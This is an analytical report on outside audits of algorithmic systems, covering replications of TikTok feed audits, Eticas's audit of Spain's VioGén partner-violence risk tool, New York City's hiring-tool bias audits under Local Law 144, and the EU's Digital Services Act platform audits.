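Repeating an audit can show whether its results still hold, but it can be hard to do. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months repeating the TikTok studies. One earlier team's code was no longer available and another's was incomplete. TikTok's web pages had changed, about a quarter of the items in the feed were now advertisements, and the platform banned five bots during the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned them so quickly that the researchers had to give up. The platform's rules can also change. Urman and colleagues report that TikTok's terms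 did not prohibit non-commercial scraping in 2021 but banned all automated collection by the end of 2022.

Mosnar and colleagues got different results from the original studies. In early 2025, the feeds of identical accounts were 10% similar, down from 35% about three and a half years earlier. They also found that watching videos for longer influenced the feed most, whereas earlier auditors had found that following a creator did.

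The researchers used EU data protection law to request TikTok's records of their bots. The viewing history matched their own logs almost exactly, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website. Following accounts may therefore have seemed to have little effect because TikTok had not registered the follows, rather than because it had changed its algorithm.

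This also casts some doubt on Eticas's finding of weak personalisation, because its nine accounts used the website and signalled their attitudes partly through likes. Nobody has shown that TikTok was already losing likes in 2022, but a check like this one could have shown at the time whether it was.

### Checking one source against another

Mosnar and colleagues caught the problem because they had two records of the same behaviour. Comparing records also protects auditors against the more serious risk of an operator giving them different results from those users get. More queries through the same channel would not reveal this, so the auditor needs a second, independently obtained source.

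In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues work out how an auditor can collect answers through the official channel and check a sample of them against what people see on the public website. The two sources rarely match perfectly, even if the operator is honest. For example, a hiring tool's official channel might record an applicant's sex, while the public site shows only a first name, from which the auditor has to guess it.

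She therefore estimates how often honest errors would cause a mismatch. If the expected rate is 6%, she should see about six mismatches in 100 comparisons. Eight would mean little, but 20 would be very hard to explain by chance. She must estimate the error rate from outside data, such as a census, because an inflated rate from the operator could make suspicious mismatches look normal.

In a simulation with income data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues could make 750 queries. When they used 127 of them for cross-checks, they detected the difference 70% of the time. With about 340 cross-checks, they detected it almost every time but had fewer queries left to measure how unfair the system was.

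An auditor cannot tell from a mismatch alone why the two sources disagree. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data channel and its public interface. A technical fault could produce these as easily as a deliberate choice could. The method also assumes that the operator does not recognise the auditor on the public site and treat her differently.

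### What the guide concedes

Cross-checking makes a finding more reliable but does not expand what an outside audit can do. Eticas concedes that outsiders have to wait until after deployment, because they work from a system's visible effects on people. By then the system may already have harmed some of them, and an outsider can only ask the operator to repair or withdraw it.

Such an audit also cannot establish whether a whole system is sound. Eticas presents it as a way to find particular faults and help regulators ask better questions. An audit using nine accounts during one election can show that something went wrong on TikTok, but not that the platform as a whole is sound.

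Anyone can open a TikTok account, but outsiders usually cannot submit test cases to a bank's credit model or see the results. Urman and colleagues argue that this is why independent audits of hiring, banking and policing are much rarer than audits of social media, even though discrimination in those fields is at least as serious. They wrote in 2024 that there were no such audits of the algorithms governments use in visa and deportation decisions.

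## An adversarial audit step by step: Spain's VioGén system

In March 2022, Eticas published one of the few independent audits of a police system. It examined VioGén, which Spain's Interior Ministry launched in 2007. When a woman reports a partner or former partner for violence, VioGén estimates the risk that he will attack her again, and this estimate sets the level of police protection she receives. Police use the system everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025 they had made more than 7.1 million risk assessments for over 831,500 women, according to the ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets the current rules.

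### How a questionnaire becomes a risk level

At the time of the audit, the officer who took a woman's complaint filled in a form with 35 risk indicators, marking each as present or absent. The software then added up the weights of the indicators that were present:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₅x₃₅

Each x is 1 if the indicator is present and 0 if absent, and each w is that indicator's weight. The developers based the weights on data from past cases. In an earlier version of the form, they also doubled the weight of some indicators they considered critical, such as death threats and the use of weapons.

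The total determines the risk level. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) gives the thresholds for that earlier version, along with the distribution of cases in 2021, when police were using its successor:

| Total score (earlier version) | Risk level | Share of active cases, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9.353 | Unappreciated | 45.30% |
| Up to 21.886 | Low | 41.82% |
| Up to 34.715 | Medium | 12.02% |
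| Up to 45.284 | High | 0.83% |
| Above 45.284 | Extreme | 0.02% |

For example, a woman with a total of 21 was rated low risk, and one more indicator with a weight of 1 would have moved her to medium. Police had to reassess an extreme case within 72 hours, but a low-risk case only every 60 days. Officers could raise the risk level the software gave, but not lower it.

Since 2019 the software has also used the form for a second calculation, which estimates the risk of homicide. If that risk is high, the software adds a notice recommending that the court seek a further expert assessment. Police also send the risk level to the judge, who decides separately whether to grant a protection order.

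The developers took police resources into account when they set the thresholds. Eticas concluded that VioGén gives only as many extreme scores as the police can afford, and that funding cuts directly reduce women's chances of protection. Criticising the developers for fitting the risk levels to a budget is fair, but the thresholds are fixed numbers, so a funding cut would not change anyone's score until someone revised them. The share of active cases at medium risk or above also more than doubled between 2015 and 2021, from 5.8% to 12.9%.

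### Working without the ministry

Eticas first approached the ministry in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of Congress helped. It offered to do a free, confidential audit of VioGén with access to the data. Officials received the idea well but did not act on it. If they had accepted, the public might never have seen the results.

In 2021 Eticas began a seven-month adversarial audit. As a substitute for the ministry's database, it used a public record of 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners, kept by the General Council of the Judiciary, which governs Spain's courts. The auditors included only the cases from 2009 to 2019 in areas that use VioGén, about 475. Of these women, 126 had previously reported violence to the police, so VioGén should have assessed them.

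To reach women who had been through the system, the auditors partnered with the Ana Bella Foundation, which runs a network of more than 27,000 survivors of gender violence. Because the subject was sensitive, Eticas hired a representative of the foundation to conduct the interviews. She spoke by phone to 31 women whom police had assessed between 2019 and 2021 in Andalusia, Valencia, Madrid or Galicia. Seven lawyers answered an online questionnaire, and two people from the foundation gave interviews. The auditors did not interview any police officers.

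### What the women described

More than 80% of the women reported problems with the questionnaire. Many had gone to the police straight after an attack and struggled to remember events in order. One had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Another thought the risk score was the distance in metres for a restraining order. About a third said nobody had told them their risk level. (The summary page, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gets this backwards and presents 35% as the share who knew it.)

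Some women had trouble even reaching the form. One said an officer called her a liar, so she waited at the station until the next shift and filed her complaint after 12 hours. A migrant woman said police refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. She travelled to another city, where officers accepted it and VioGén rated her at high risk.

Eticas also describes the risk that women living in Spain without papers take when they report violence. If a court confirms the violence and grants protection, a woman can apply to regularise her stay, but otherwise the authorities start deportation proceedings. An "unappreciated" rating is unlikely to help her case.

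A test of the scoring formula would have missed all of this, because the formula applies only after an officer has completed a form. About 73% of the women killed in the areas and years that Eticas studied had never reported their partner, so even a perfectly accurate formula could not have protected them.

The interviews are weaker evidence about the quality of the scores. All the women came through one support network, and Eticas accepts that they do not represent everyone who reports violence. Yet it writes that the problems they described led to poor or biased inputs in 80% of cases. A woman can find the questions confusing even if her form is filled in accurately. To check whether the inputs were wrong, the auditors would have had to compare the completed forms with the women's accounts.

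### Checking the headline figures

Eticas reports that only one in seven women who asked the police for protection in 2021 received it. It bases this on the 12.9% of active cases rated medium risk or above, which is closer to one in eight. Active cases are those the police were still following, including some reported in earlier years. A woman rated high risk when she reported may have dropped to low by the time of the count, so the figure does not show how many women received protection after asking for it.

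The claim that officers raised the score in only 5% of cases comes from a 2014 thesis by Jorge Zurita Bayona, which found that they kept the automatic level in 95% of cases. He was hardly a hostile source, since *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, the ministry's book on VioGén by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, lists him as a contributor. But the figure was eight years old when the audit came out, and the police had changed the form by then.

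The 5% figure matters legally because a Spanish law of 2015 provides for audits of fully automated decisions by public bodies. The ministry treats VioGén's score as a recommendation to the officer, which puts it outside that rule. Eticas argues that a recommendation officers accept 95% of the time is automated in practice and should be audited too. That is a reasonable argument for an audit, but it isn't evidence that officers were wrong to accept the scores. Eticas had no officers' accounts or case files, so it could not tell how often officers should have raised a score.

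### What a record of homicides can show

Eticas's most striking claim is that, among women who were later killed, VioGén had systematically given lower risk scores to those without children. However, the information Eticas lists from the public record does not include VioGén scores. Eticas used protection orders instead, and treated a woman who had reported violence but had no order as a case that VioGén had missed. Judges grant those orders, and Eticas acknowledges that its data reflect their decisions as well as the algorithm's.

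The record also contains only women who died:

| | Killed | Not killed |
|---|---|---|
| Had a protection order | 55 | Not in the record |
| Had no protection order | 71 | Not in the record |

An auditor can use the first column to calculate recall, the share of the women killed who had an order. Recall was 55 out of 126, or 44%. The deaths of the 71 women who had reported violence but got no order are also a good reason to investigate. But the auditor needs the second column to measure false alarms or overall accuracy.

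Suppose 100,000 women had reported violence. If 10,000 of them had received orders, that would be 10% of all the women, compared with 44% of those killed, and the judges would have been fairly good at identifying women in danger. If 44,000 had received orders, the women killed would have been no more likely than anyone else to have one, and the judges would have done no better than choosing at random. The homicide record would be the same in both cases.

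The record also leaves out women whose lives the orders saved, which could distort the comparison between women with and without children. Of the women killed, 48 of the 100 with children had an order, compared with 6 of the 21 without. (The record lacks this information for the other five.) Eticas describes this gap of about 19 percentage points as a 44% difference because it measures the gap relative to the overall recall.

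The same numbers could arise even if judges treated both groups equally. Suppose 104 women with children and 30 without would be killed unless an order saved them, and judges gave orders to half of each group. If the orders saved 4 of the 52 mothers who received them and 9 of the 15 women without children, then 48 of the 100 mothers killed would have had orders, compared with 6 of the 21 women without children. Orders might protect mothers less well because a violent father can keep visiting rights, which worried some of the women interviewed. The difference in success rates is extreme in this example, but a smaller one could explain part of the gap.

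Chance could also explain the gap. If having children made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten. Eticas compared women by five characteristics, which made such a gap more likely to appear in at least one comparison. It found almost the same recall for women with children under 18 (44%) as for all the others (45%).

The audit therefore gives the ministry a reason to compare scores for women with and without children in its own data, but it does not establish that VioGén is biased. A news summary on Eticas's web page for the audit goes further, claiming that VioGén's flaws cause it to rank women's risk too low.

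### The developers' own studies

The developers had the data the auditors lacked. To validate the earlier version of the form, they followed 3,907 women who reported violence in the autumn of 2015 until the end of April 2016. They built the scoring model on 60% of the cases and tested it on the rest.

Eticas quotes the results they later published for the homicide scale. The scale scored 0.80 on the ranking measure that researchers used for Epic's sepsis model, where guessing would score 0.5. It flagged 84% of the cases that ended in homicide and left 60% of the others unflagged.

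The developers also reported that 19% of flagged cases ended in homicide. Given their other figures, this is possible only if about one case in ten in their sample was a homicide, but homicides are far rarer in reality. In the first half of 2021, Spain had 70,723 police reports of partner violence and 21 partner homicides. Even if all 21 victims had reported their partners, a scale this accurate would have flagged about 18 of them along with some 28,000 other cases. Only about one flag in 1,600 would have preceded a killing. That rate may be acceptable for a notice that recommends further assessment, but it would be a poor basis for deciding who gets a police guard.

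Eticas complains that most studies of VioGén come from people who helped build it or have ties to the ministry or police. *Policía predictiva*, by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues, cites one of these studies as evidence that VioGén reduces repeat violence, but says that outside researchers can't get the data needed to detect discrimination.

A team at the University of Valencia had somewhat better access and analysed samples of VioGén data. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, says the team left out any information covered by confidentiality agreements. She adds that the EU's AI Act may not apply to VioGén, because the system does not adapt after deployment. If so, the act would not require the ministry to open it to auditors.

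### What changed in VioGén 2

The ministry introduced a new platform, VioGén 2, in October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). New rules for the police took effect at the end of June 2025. Several of them address problems that Eticas had raised:

| Problem in the 2022 audit | Rule in the 2025 protocol |
|---|---|
| VioGén rated 45% of active cases as "unappreciated" risk | The lowest level is now "low" |
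| About a third of the women interviewed did not know their risk level | Officers must tell the woman her level and the main reasons for it, and keep proof that they did |
| Women answered the questions while in shock | Officers can redo the form for up to 72 hours before it becomes final |
| The ministry might add machine learning without public debate | The system does not use machine learning |

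Spain's Interior Ministry says the "unappreciated" label was misleading because some women in that category later suffered serious attacks. But a new label does not by itself give anyone more protection. Police can wait up to 90 days to reassess a woman rated low-risk if no court measures are in force. Officers still cannot lower a score.

The Ana Bella Foundation was a partner in the audit. In a testimonial published by Galdon-Clavell and colleagues, its founder says that the partnership contributed to the redesigned system, VioGén 2, and that the audit was "instrumental in saving the lives of women". She gives no evidence for either claim.

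In the preamble to the new rules, Spain's Interior Ministry credits 17 years of professional experience and does not mention any outside audit. Some of the changes may also predate the audit, since Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy says the protocol brings together instructions issued since 2018. The software company SAS had announced an agreement to add data analytics to VioGén in December 2020, before the audit began. The Interior Ministry also has its own source of criticism, a board that reviews fatal cases and, according to the ministry's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence*, helps improve the protocols.

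The audit may still have put pressure on officials. Better evidence of that would be a ministry document that cites the audit, or a new rule that adopts one of its more unusual recommendations, such as having officers justify in writing every score they leave unchanged.

Criticism has continued under the new rules. The Comunidad de Madrid, the regional government, said in a statement that three of the last four women killed there since October 2025, allegedly by partners or former partners, had been classified as low risk. It asked for a thorough review of the questionnaires. This is another sample of only homicide victims. In 2021 the two lowest levels contained 87% of active cases, so even random scores would have put most victims in those levels.

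### The later audit of RisCanvi

Eticas again combined interviews with a comparison of outcomes when it audited RisCanvi, the prison risk tool that Catalonia has used since 2009. Its partner in the audit, *Automating (In)Justice*, was the human rights group Irídia. According to Women in AI's *Announcing the Results of the First DIVERSIFAIR Audit*, the auditors found bias in the risk classifications and criticised the role of static factors, such as past offences, which prisoners cannot change.

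The Catalan authorities commissioned their own audit of RisCanvi, which came out in early 2024. Martínez Garay reports that the audit led to proposals to add AI to the tool.

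## New York's hiring law: what a mandatory bias audit measures

Spain's Interior Ministry could let Eticas's offer of a free audit lapse, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain kinds of hiring software to obtain an independent audit every year and publish the results. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city has enforced it since July 5, 2023. Because publication is mandatory, researchers have been able to compare a large set of audits.

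### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an audit of software that gives applicants a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the rules of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, this phrase applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs the score and an interview equally can therefore fall outside the law.

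A computer must also have determined at least part of the scoring method, so the law does not cover a points formula that staff wrote by hand. It also does not cover software that searches a database for people to invite to apply, because those people are not yet applicants.

The auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. She cannot have helped build, sell or use it, and she cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The department does not approve or license auditors. A vendor may commission one audit for all its customers, but each employer is still responsible for having a valid audit.

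The employer must post a summary of the audit in the careers section of its website, including the source of the data and the results for each group. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, but a general notice on the website is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, though the employer does not have to offer one.

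The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

The law sets no pass mark, and according to the city's guidance, employers do not have to take any specific action because of an audit's results. The department's rules include an example of a hypothetical employer that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median. The employer could publish that result, keep using the tool and comply fully with Local Law 144. It might still be breaking discrimination law, but a different body, the city's Commission on Human Rights, handles those complaints.

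### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%. To get the women's impact ratio, the auditor divides their rate by that of the most selected group:

0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8

Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline that American federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, where a hiring practice puts one group at a disadvantage. The women's ratio is exactly 0.8, so the tool just meets the guideline. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination, and the federal employment commission calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

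New York's auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. They do not have to consider age, disability or pregnancy. They may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for small groups are erratic. In another of the department's invented examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. But if auditors leave out small categories, they may not measure how a tool treats Indigenous applicants at all.

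For tools that score applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Employers rarely set their cutoff exactly at the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 75 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate, but the impact ratio in the audit is still 1.

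The ratio also covers only people who applied, so it misses anyone whom the employer's reputation put off.

### When nobody recorded an applicant's sex

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. New York does not let auditors infer either, for instance from a name, so auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation and report only how many there were.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how much difference this could make. They took one group at a time and supposed that all the missing applicants belonged to it. The tool might have rejected every one of them or selected every one, which gives a lowest and a highest possible selection rate:

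selected ÷ (applied + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (applied + missing)

Suppose another 20 people of unknown sex apply in the example above. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the women's figures could be any of these:

| Who the 20 missing applicants are | Women selected | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 40 of 100 | 40.0% | 0.80 |
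| All women, none selected | 40 of 120 | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| All women, all selected | 60 of 120 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| Half women, none of those selected | 40 of 110 | 36.4% | 0.73 |
| Half women, all of those selected | 50 of 110 | 45.5% | 0.91 |

The published ratio would be 0.8 whether the tool treated women exactly like men or fell well short of the four-fifths rule. The last two rows use a milder assumption, that the missing applicants split between the sexes in the same proportions as the others.

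An auditor can often narrow this range by counting how many of the missing applicants the tool selected. If the tool selected 9 of the 20, and all of them were women, the ratio would be 0.82. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits include this count, which the law does not require.

### Null compliance

The first large study of the law, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), tested whether job seekers could find the audits. About five months after enforcement began, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

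The students found no audits for about 95% of the employers, but these employers were not necessarily all breaking the law. Some may not have used automated hiring tools, and others may have decided that their tool did not carry enough weight in their decisions for the law to apply. Two employers can use the same tool and have different obligations, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer may also have sent its notices by email, or posted its audit somewhere the students did not look.

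Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was never subject to it. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply, but not those that break the law.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fines could reach at most $547,500 a year, whereas a discrimination case can cost much more. A published audit with a low ratio could help someone bring such a case. Some employers may have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and decided not to post it. The published audits therefore probably look better than a complete set would.

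### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and more widely, spending hundreds of hours between July 2023 and November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which had already criticised the law's audits as too narrow, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

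The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers could find only 13 follow-up reports from 2024 for the 25 reports from 2023.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Audits missing the race or sex of some applicants | 83% |
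| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| Impact ratios that could be below 0.8 if all missing applicants belonged to one group | 70% |
| Impact ratios that could be below 0.8 if missing applicants resembled the rest | 28% |
| Audits in which the researchers could not identify the job | 62% |
| Audits in which they could not find when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires | 86% |

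The 70% figure is a worst case, which assumes that every missing applicant belongs to the group in question and that the tool rejected all of them. It does not mean that 70% of the ratios hide discrimination. For a group with few known applicants, a handful of missing ones can change the ratio drastically, and some of the 70% must come from such groups. The 28% figure assumes that the missing applicants are a typical mix, which Gerchick and colleagues also consider unlikely. The true share could be well below either figure, since both count every ratio that might be too low. But a reader who sees a ratio above 0.8 in one of these audits often cannot rule out that the real one is lower.

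Some of the data had little to do with real applicants. The law normally requires records of a tool's actual use, but an auditor may use "test data" if there are too few records for a statistically significant result. The department has set no standard for test data, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores tend to give every group a ratio near 1, regardless of how the tool treats real people. Shea Brown's firm, BABL AI, audited a HackerRank image-analysis tool using test data that gave every group the same selection rate.

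Real data can mislead too, because the law lets auditors pool applicants from several employers. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Suppose a vendor pools 10,000 applicants, half of them women, and 200 come from one small firm. That firm has set a high threshold, and the tool selects 40 of its 100 men but 20 of its 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. If the other employers select 40% of both sexes, the pooled ratio is 0.99, and the firm can post that figure on its website as its own audit result.

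Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all published reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and the researchers think these reports probably included results from the same underlying analyses.

Auditors also interpreted the formula differently. The city's definition compares every group with the most selected one, so an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1. Most of these came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining results sometimes compared groups with one that was not the most selected.

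### Why 96% and 53% can both be right

The two studies seem to disagree about how often tools fall short of the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the impact ratios in the reports they reviewed were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in more than half of the audits they reviewed.

The difference comes mostly from what they counted. A full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, the chance of at least one low ratio in an audit would be:

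1 − 0.96²³ ≈ 0.61

That is close to the 53% that Gerchick and colleagues found. The calculation shows only that the two results are compatible, because the ratios in an audit are not really independent and the second study covered many more audits.

Neither percentage is a good measure of discrimination by itself. The 96% includes the most selected groups, whose ratio is 1 by definition, so it can make the tools look fairer than they are. The 53% can exaggerate discrimination, because with so many comparisons some low ratios will occur by chance. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found were in comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. They found none in the comparisons by sex alone, where the groups are largest. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool favoured a group of white applicants over a group of non-white applicants by enough to break the four-fifths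 rule. The rest showed no clear pattern.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department mainly waited for complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools in that period, as Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports. The department testified to the City Council that its policy was "an education-first approach" and that it had received few complaints.

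That number is poor evidence that employers were complying. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told the caller to take the complaint to the employer. Applicants would also have trouble knowing they had grounds to complain, since an employer that ignores the law does not tell them it is using a tool.

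The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

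The department took the names of those 32 companies from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had published of companies with audits. Even a careful review could therefore have found faults in those audits, but it would have missed the most basic violation, an employer's failure to publish a required audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renewed their audits, and sometimes ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also would not commit to investigating all the possible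 violations the Comptroller had found.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that the department could do so and rarely did. If the staff are right, the city does not need a new law to start looking for employers that have published nothing.

### What the city did in 2026

The department got a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, after Zohran Mamdani became mayor. Levine had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where his work included discrimination by AI. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a tougher approach to enforcement in general.

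In May, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside the department. The office would run an online portal for complaints about AI in hiring, housing, credit and city services. It could recommend enforcement but not impose fines. The portal would address the misdirected calls, but applicants might still never learn that a tool had rejected them.

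In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still wrote in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that enforcement of Local Law 144 would tighten if the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine spoke at a City Council hearing on AI in October, shortly after a speech in which he emphasised enforcing existing laws.

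Illinois and Connecticut have chosen different rules for hiring software. Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois for an employer to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, regardless of any audit's results. Connecticut borrowed parts of New York's framework for a law that takes effect in October 2027, but left out the compulsory audit. Employers there will have to tell applicants about the tool and the data it uses. If someone sues, a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, which gives employers a reason to test voluntarily.

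### The auditors' side

Auditors have also complained about the law. Groves and colleagues interviewed some of them and studied the public comments on the draft rules. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of that research, auditors had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the rules were so open to interpretation that a dishonest company could choose whichever data looked best. The public comments showed that industry lobbying had influenced the definition of a covered tool.

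BABL AI produced 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Unlike most auditors, it stated whether a tool had "passed", even for a tool from the vendor Eightfold for which most applicants' race or sex was missing. The researchers found no published BABL AI audit in which a tool had failed. Clients' choices about which results to publish may partly explain this, since a vendor can fix or drop a failing tool before posting anything. Brown himself has called for public criteria and accredited auditors, and Gerchick and colleagues also want published guidelines for deciding whether a tool passes.

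The auditing firms have a commercial interest in the rules. Eticas objects that New York's calculation is too narrow, but it sells the broader kind of audit, and BABL AI could benefit if accreditation kept out cheaper competitors. Timko and Schmidt, who advise employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, write for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the reports. Still, the auditors' complaint about access to data goes against their interest in presenting their audits as reliable, and the missing data in the published reports supports their complaint.

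### Whether hiring has changed

Neither study found evidence that the law has changed who gets hired. Wright and colleagues argue that the law's design prevents researchers from telling whether discrimination has fallen, risen or become harder to monitor. Researchers do not know which employers use the tools, and they see results only from employers that choose to publish them.

Comparing successive audits of the same tool does not solve this problem. Gerchick and colleagues compared the 13 pairs of audits from 2023 and 2024, but some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. Others used newer data but did not identify the version of the tool. If a ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, a reader could not tell whether the vendor had corrected the tool, different people had applied, or the auditor had pooled data from different employers.

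The law was supposed to work partly through applicants, who could read the audits and avoid employers with unfair tools. To do that, applicants would have to find an audit before applying and be able to turn down the job. Even the 155 students, who were looking for audits, found them at fewer than one employer in 20.

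## The EU's platform audits: checking documents or checking behaviour

The EU's Digital Services Act requires broader audits than New York, where auditors calculate one kind of ratio. Auditors under the act must check whether the largest online platforms meet nearly every duty it places on them, from answering complaints to reducing risks to elections. They have a right to see internal records and question staff. In the first round, however, most auditors checked whether a platform had suitable rules and procedures, and seldom measured what its algorithms showed people.

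### What Article 37 requires

Like Article 40, Article 37 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Each must undergo and pay for an independent audit every year (Google, 2025). Nineteen services published their first reports at the end of 2024. Most hired one of the big accounting firms, though X chose FTI Consulting. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists EY as the auditor of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG for TikTok, and Deloitte for LinkedIn.

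The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). The platform must give the auditor access to data, staff, premises, computer systems and testing environments. For each duty, the auditor concludes that the platform complied ("positive"), complied but could improve ("positive with comments"), or did not comply ("negative"). She needs "reasonable assurance", defined as high but not absolute, for each conclusion, and must explain why if she cannot reach it. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

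Two of the rules give auditors a lot of discretion. Under one, auditors set the criteria for compliance using information from the platform, including the benchmarks it uses to judge itself. Under the other, they must analyse information about the platform's algorithms, but they have to test the algorithms only if they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary.

If the audit opinion is not fully positive, the platform has one month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to adopt a plan for carrying them out. It can reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures, according to the text of Article 37 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. A negative opinion carries no penalty of its own. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but it must establish the breach itself.

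### A standard made for ledgers

The accounting firms worked to ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial accounts. Its methods of gathering evidence come from financial auditing:

| Technique | What the auditor does | How it could apply to a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines documents, settings or samples of code | Reads the policy on advertising to children |
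| Observation | Watches someone carry out a procedure | Sits beside a moderator who is handling complaints |
| Inquiry | Questions people inside or outside the company | Asks engineers how they estimate a user's age |
| Confirmation | Gets evidence directly from a third party | Asks an advertiser which targeting options it was offered |
| Re-performance | Repeats a procedure independently | Reports an illegal post and waits for the receipt |

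These techniques work well for stable procedures. If a company requires two signatures on every large payment, an auditor can check some payments, and the rule will normally work the same way next month. But a recommender system keeps retraining on what people watch, and its engineers keep trying new versions. A setting that reduced personalisation in March may have little effect in June, even if nobody has changed it.

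The size of the samples also suits simple procedures better. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, found that EY typically checked 25 cases when a procedure had produced more than 250, and at least 15 more if it found an exception. Suppose a platform fails to send a receipt for 5% of the illegal posts that people report. The chance that 25 randomly chosen reports include no failure is:

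0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

The auditor would miss the fault more than a quarter of the time. EY's report on Snapchat used a 5% margin for error, so it was meant to catch faults of about this size. An auditor can mark each receipt as sent or not sent, but can't judge a recommended video on its own, because the harm may lie in what a teenager sees over several weeks.

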